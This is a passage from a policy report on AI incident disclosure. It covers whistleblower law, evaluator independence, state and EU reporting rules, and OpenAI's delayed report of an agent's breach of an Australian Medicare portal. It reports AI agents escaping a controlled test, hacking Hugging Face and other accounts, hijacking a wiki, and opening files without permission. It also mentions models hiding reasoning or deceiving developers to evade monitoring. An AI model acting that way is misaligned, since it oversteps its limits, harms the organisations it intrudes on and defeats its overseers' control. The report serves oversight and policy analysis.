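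California has since closed part of this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. Large AI developers may not punish employees who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger is not illegal. But the law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to journalists, so it probably would not protect the people who spoke to Axios. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

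Several AI company employees had resigned and spoken out by February 2026 (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him and kept his job, so Anthropic evidently lets its staff say such things (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

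These statements tell the public what insiders believe but leave out the test results behind those beliefs, which staff usually can't publish without breaking their contracts. So readers have to decide how far to trust Coxon's judgment, but they need evidence that an independent expert could check.

### Whether outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could provide that. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as October 5 both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

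The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for another developer at the same time. These precautions are ordinary, and much better than giving the companies control over the report. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, how a company trained its model may explain why the model hides its reasoning.

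Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

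Even occasional vetoes could make the industry look safer to the public than it does to evaluators. Suppose one in five evaluation reports is alarming, and companies approve half of those but 95% of the reassuring ones. About 12% of published reports would then be alarming, instead of 20%.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the groups edited its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access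 they eventually got. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

An evaluator who needs a developer's invitation has a reason to soften criticism, and better contract terms can't fix that. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would go further, because a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by not inviting them back.

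### Warning or advertisement

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts them with tobacco executives, who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to keep asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they have built. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

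A company can also profit more simply from warning about its own product, since calling it "too dangerous to release" implies that it is extremely capable. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings about AI, launched their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

Kayser-Bril's political evidence is thin. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 didn't keep to it. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed the letter calling for it. He also thinks that talk of existential risk helped weaken the European Union's AI Act. Yet the version agreed in December 2023 included duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the original 2021 proposal lacked.

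A company can also lose customers by publishing warnings. After Anthropic described the blackmail test, some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company, and Fortune's newsletter raised the concern that competitors would respond to the backlash by saying less. In November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day Axios published its report, according to IBTimes UK, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

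A company's warning can be both sincere and good publicity, so it helps to ask what each motive would lead the company to do.

| What to look at | If the aim is promotion | If the aim is to warn | What AI companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Describe how powerful the model is | Describe faults, including the company's own mistakes | Both |
| Cost | Give up little, or delay briefly before a launch | Accept losses that outsiders can confirm | OpenAI stopped some work for eleven days and postponed a model, then released others |
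| Private views | Be calmer in private | Be at least as worried in private | Coxon says executives are more worried in private, but no documents are public |
| Outside checks | Control what evaluators publish | Let them publish freely | Still in dispute in October 2026 |

The evidence so far suggests that the researchers are sincere. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". That denial alone is weak evidence, but NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, and few people would give up that much money for publicity. The executives' sincerity is harder to judge because they gain from a rising share price and can choose which dangers to mention. Even a self-interested warning might be true, so a regulator should still ask to see the tests.

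Developers' private views would be the most informative evidence. Supran and his colleagues could compare Exxon's internal projections with its advertising because the documents had become public, but this happened decades too late to influence the decisions involved. A congressional committee could subpoena the AI companies' internal risk estimates now and compare them with what executives have told the public and their investors. Kayser-Bril would have a strong case if the private figures were much lower, and Coxon would if they were higher.

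## What the law makes AI developers disclose, tested on one breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and opened files it had no permission to see. The government learned of this 84 days later. OpenAI may not have broken any AI disclosure law through this delay, because those laws mostly cover incidents that have already killed or injured people, and they require developers to report to regulators rather than to the victim.

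### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it unless there is a data breach, investors are affected, consumers are harmed or an industry-specific reporting rule applies.

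Three states have gone further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois duties to report incidents both begin on January 1, 2027.

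The three laws share most of their definitions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer is one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

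Developers must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

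Only the deception clause covers incidents in which nobody has yet come to harm.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadline in days. OpenAI has signed it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Penalty |
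|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | None to the reports; an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has happened or having facts that support a reasonable belief in one; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | None to the reports; a yearly summary from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
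| Illinois SB 315 (incident reports from January 1, 2027) | The same | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | The state emergency agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | None to the reports; a yearly summary by January 2029 | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Serious incident, such as a death, grave damage to property or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general right to see the reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
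| US securities rules (in force) | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | Investors, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone can read the filing | Set case by case |

The state fines are small. California's maximum, $1 million, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example, where a bad test result would cut a developer's value by $50 billion, staying silent would avoid a loss 50,000 times that fine. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but the final version cut both by 90%. All three states give smaller frontier developers the same duty to report, but these clauses fine only large developers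 for failing to do so.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. This is a real gain, since only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had published risk tests at release. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

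Disclosure duties are much weaker for models a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request a copy. Under similar rules, the pathogen laboratory would send its estimate of 1 in 1,000 to an emergency office, and the people living next door would not see it.

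SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This covers lying more easily than withholding information, because a developer that says nothing about a breach probably hasn't made a statement.

Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. Developers must publish the auditor's report with redactions, and may give officials the redacted version too when they ask for the report. Developers may also limit the auditor's note-taking. The audit covers the developer's framework and publications, so an auditor would look at incident reports only indirectly, by checking whether the developer followed its own plan for handling incidents.

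### The accord, the federal bills and the threat to state laws

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It gives the public no right to any report.

Congress had not passed a general reporting law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September. One pending bill would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a *duty of care*, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary ask them for evidence. This might produce useful documents, but the public would see them only if the final law required their release.

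Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a federal database to which companies would report failures, as airlines and medical device makers already do.

The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order directs the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws and threatens to cut some states' broadband funding, according to IAPP. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. The order can't repeal state laws, but a court might strike them down and Congress could override them. All three states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if one is created.

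### How the Medicare breach came to light

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, and OpenAI did not notice at the time.

OpenAI went looking because of a different attack. In July, a group of its agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face. HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions, but its announcement, quoted in Scientific American, described the language model behind them as "still not known". OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.

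OpenAI seems to have been slow to notice this attack too. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI learned of the agents' hacking well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal said that its platform was secure and that the agents had exploited a fault in the customer's code, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's first statement was therefore incomplete, but it did disclose that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

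OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI systems flagging material for people to examine. The reviewers found the Australian breach in August. On September 10 OpenAI told the government in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

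Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and the mailbox, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his country's "extreme concern". Lehane conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster". The 50 petabytes may explain why the search took until August, but they don't explain the wait after the reviewers had found the breach.

By then OpenAI had faced criticism for keeping another incident quiet. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. On September 5 the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents" (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). It had already found the Medicare breach by then, but Australia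 did not learn of it for another five days.

### Would anyone have had to report it?

California's law probably doesn't require OpenAI to disclose the breach. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and reading files on a statistics portal does far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is the deception clause, which applies only if a model deceives its own developer. The agent trespassed on someone else's website, but the clause might still apply if the agent disguised its traffic to get past OpenAI's monitoring and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent's model would also have to be above the computing threshold.

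A lawyer could make a better case that the Hugging Face attack qualified, because those agents escaped a controlled test. But an agent that escapes through a software fault hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

The definition requires a death or an injury, which fits badly with the reason California gave for having it. The legislature wrote that timely reports would let the government respond when new capabilities "may pose a threat to the public". A system that breaks into a government portal by itself is an early sign of such a threat, and officials would want to hear about it before a similar system reached a hospital or a power station. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report influenced the law, had advised lawmakers to choose reporting thresholds that suit their aims, but this threshold mostly suits counting casualties.

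If the breach qualified everywhere and the New York and Illinois laws were already in force, the deadlines would depend on the day OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI has said only that it found it in August.

| Rule | Deadline if OpenAI found the breach on August 1 | Deadline if it found the breach on August 31 | Would September 10 have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 16 | September 15 | Only if OpenAI found it on August 26 or later |
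| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | August 4 | September 3 | No |
| EU code, 5 days | August 6 | September 5 | No |

The reporting period could have started earlier in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. An analyst who reads a log showing an OpenAI agent inside an Australian government portal may form that belief the same afternoon, even if the company needs another two weeks to be sure. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is still investigating has more room to argue that it hasn't discovered one yet.

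None of these deadlines runs from the day of the breach. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and a 72-hour rule would have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days. So most of the delay came from poor monitoring. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and the states can fine them for breaking those frameworks, but a company that promises very little monitoring can easily comply.

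The European code is the most likely of these rules to cover the breach, because it lists cyberattacks as well as deaths and injuries. Its coverage would still be open to dispute, because the portal is in Australia, the intrusion may not have been serious enough, and the agent may have run on a model that OpenAI never offered in Europe.

The reports would also all have gone to authorities outside Australia. California's emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but not to foreign governments or the owner of the computer that an agent broke into. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include Australia, but it isn't required to share them.

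Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap. They generally require the organisation whose data was exposed to notify people, and Australia's law does too. The Australian agency couldn't warn anyone about an intrusion it hadn't noticed, and the company that had noticed it had no clear duty to tell the agency.

### Whether the public would have found out

The public would have learned little under the state laws. An Australian who asked California for the report would get nothing, because the law exempts such reports from records requests. Officials could mention the breach in a yearly summary without naming OpenAI, the portal or perhaps even the country. A similar incident in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2029.

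California justifies the exemption by saying that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a security hole secret until somebody fixes it, but not to keep the whole report secret permanently. The law sets no end date for the exemption.

New York might become more open, because its new office can write rules that require developers to publish more, including information after an incident. For example, it could order a developer to publish a short account once the victim has repaired the fault.

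The public learned about all three OpenAI incidents of 2026 only because the victim detected the attack, journalists exposed it or the company eventually reported it. A small organisation might never detect an intruder that OpenAI itself missed for weeks, and reporters can't investigate an incident nobody has told them about.

### What investors hear

Of the routes in the table, only securities filings go directly to the public. They would not have helped here because the SEC's rule covers only public companies, and OpenAI was still preparing to sell its shares in September.

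Even a listed developer would probably not have had to disclose the breach under this rule. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own computer systems or the information on them, whereas OpenAI's agent endangered someone else's. The company must also judge the incident material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a breach cost a $1 trillion company about $10 million in legal fees and repairs, it would lose 0.001% of its value, and most investors wouldn't care, even though the people whose records were read might care a great deal.

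Listed companies have to file a notice when something important happens, but their notices about AI rarely mention its risks. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the AI-related notices from 1,741 companies were almost exclusively about commercial ventures, such as licensing deals and computing contracts. This finding is provisional because it isn't based on a full analysis of the notices' text. It also doesn't show that companies broke the law, since many AI failures may have been too small to matter to investors.

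Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose using the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule as a model for deciding which AI incidents are material, which would give companies a clearer standard. But investors mainly want to know what an incident will cost the company, and because liability is limited, a company may pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe.

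### Compelled speech

A company could challenge a wider disclosure duty under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

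This objection is fairly weak against incident reports. Whether an agent entered the portal on June 18 is a question of fact, and a company that reports the date and the files involved isn't endorsing a view. On California's form, a company also explains why an incident qualifies, which takes some judgment, but the explanation goes to an official and not to the public.

The objection is stronger against a duty to publish the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree widely about these probabilities, so a court might not consider an estimate uncontroversial. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring a company to publish only estimates it has already made, with its own explanation of how uncertain they are. The company would then be disclosing a fact about its own assessment rather than repeating the government's opinion. But this rule might encourage companies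 to stop making estimates, unless the law also required them to test their models.

### Trade secrets and help to attackers

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose, among other things, what share of their computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also take seriously the worry that this openness would reveal how a company works. Competitors could learn where a company uses AI in its research, and if they saw that it had moved much more computing to internal models, they might hurry to do the same. Attackers, or a model with goals of its own, could use a detailed account of the safeguards to evade them.

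They propose tiered access, in which the public gets general summaries and regulators or trusted outsiders get the sensitive details. Some facts could also become public after a short delay. Companies have often published similar information without obvious damage. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff had reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from one internal model.

Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it finds, but argue that finding a dangerous practice early is in the developer's own interest. That is true if the practice would otherwise lead to an accident that is expensive for the developer, but the argument is much less convincing when other people would bear most of the damage.

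Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a report like the one Australia needed. OpenAI could have told the government which portal its agent had entered, when, and which files it had opened, without revealing anything about how it trains models. Disclosure is harder when the cause of an incident is a trade secret, such as a training method that teaches a model to hide its actions. A regulator might need to know the method, but the victim would need to know only what the model did.

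Outside reviewers can also find faults in a company's monitoring before an agent exploits them. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing a list of them before they were fixed would have been dangerous, but Anthropic could safely have disclosed that an outsider had found several.

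### Reporting too early

An early report may be wrong. Suppose a developer's review flags 100 possible intrusions, of which ten are real, and it takes three weeks to find out which. If the developer reports all 100 immediately, 90 organisations search for an intruder who was never there, which wastes 90 days of work if each search takes one day of staff time. If the developer waits, ten organisations each have an intrusion they don't know about for three weeks, a total of 210 days.

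Waiting might be sensible for ten hobby websites, but if one of the ten is a hospital or a laboratory that stores pathogens, 90 wasted days are acceptable. A good rule could set a lower standard of proof for organisations where a breach could kill people. It could also require a short warning first and a full report later. The European code provides for an initial report followed by fuller ones, and all three state laws let developers amend a report when they learn more.

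Too many reports could overwhelm regulators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It treats the threshold for compulsory reports, the use of voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses as separate choices. In American aviation, for example, pilots and others can report near misses voluntarily to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. A similar system for AI could accept reports of minor cases without the threat of a fine. The Medicare breach seems too serious to leave to voluntary reporting, since OpenAI already had the option of telling Australia in August.

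### How soon a government should hear

On October 13 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would contact affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" it had identified an incident. He didn't offer a deadline, and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times.

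The two statements sound alike but could lead to very different results. Shanmugam wanted governments to hear about an incident while the company was still working out what had happened. Lehane's promise lets the company decide when it is confident enough to report, so a slow investigation would not break the promise. In the Australian case, OpenAI could have kept that promise by saying it had not been confident until September.

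Lehane made a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". A company with users in a hundred countries can't easily guess which a given government wants. He supported legislation and eventually international standards, and compared the task with the established rules for reporting software flaws. Singapore could legislate a 72-hour limit that starts from a reasonable belief.

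A deadline for telling governments would not determine when the public finds out. When OpenAI finds a breach in its review, it lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named. If the organisation chooses not to be, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is considerate to a small company that might lose customers, but if the victim is a government department, officials would decide whether citizens learn of the department's security failure.
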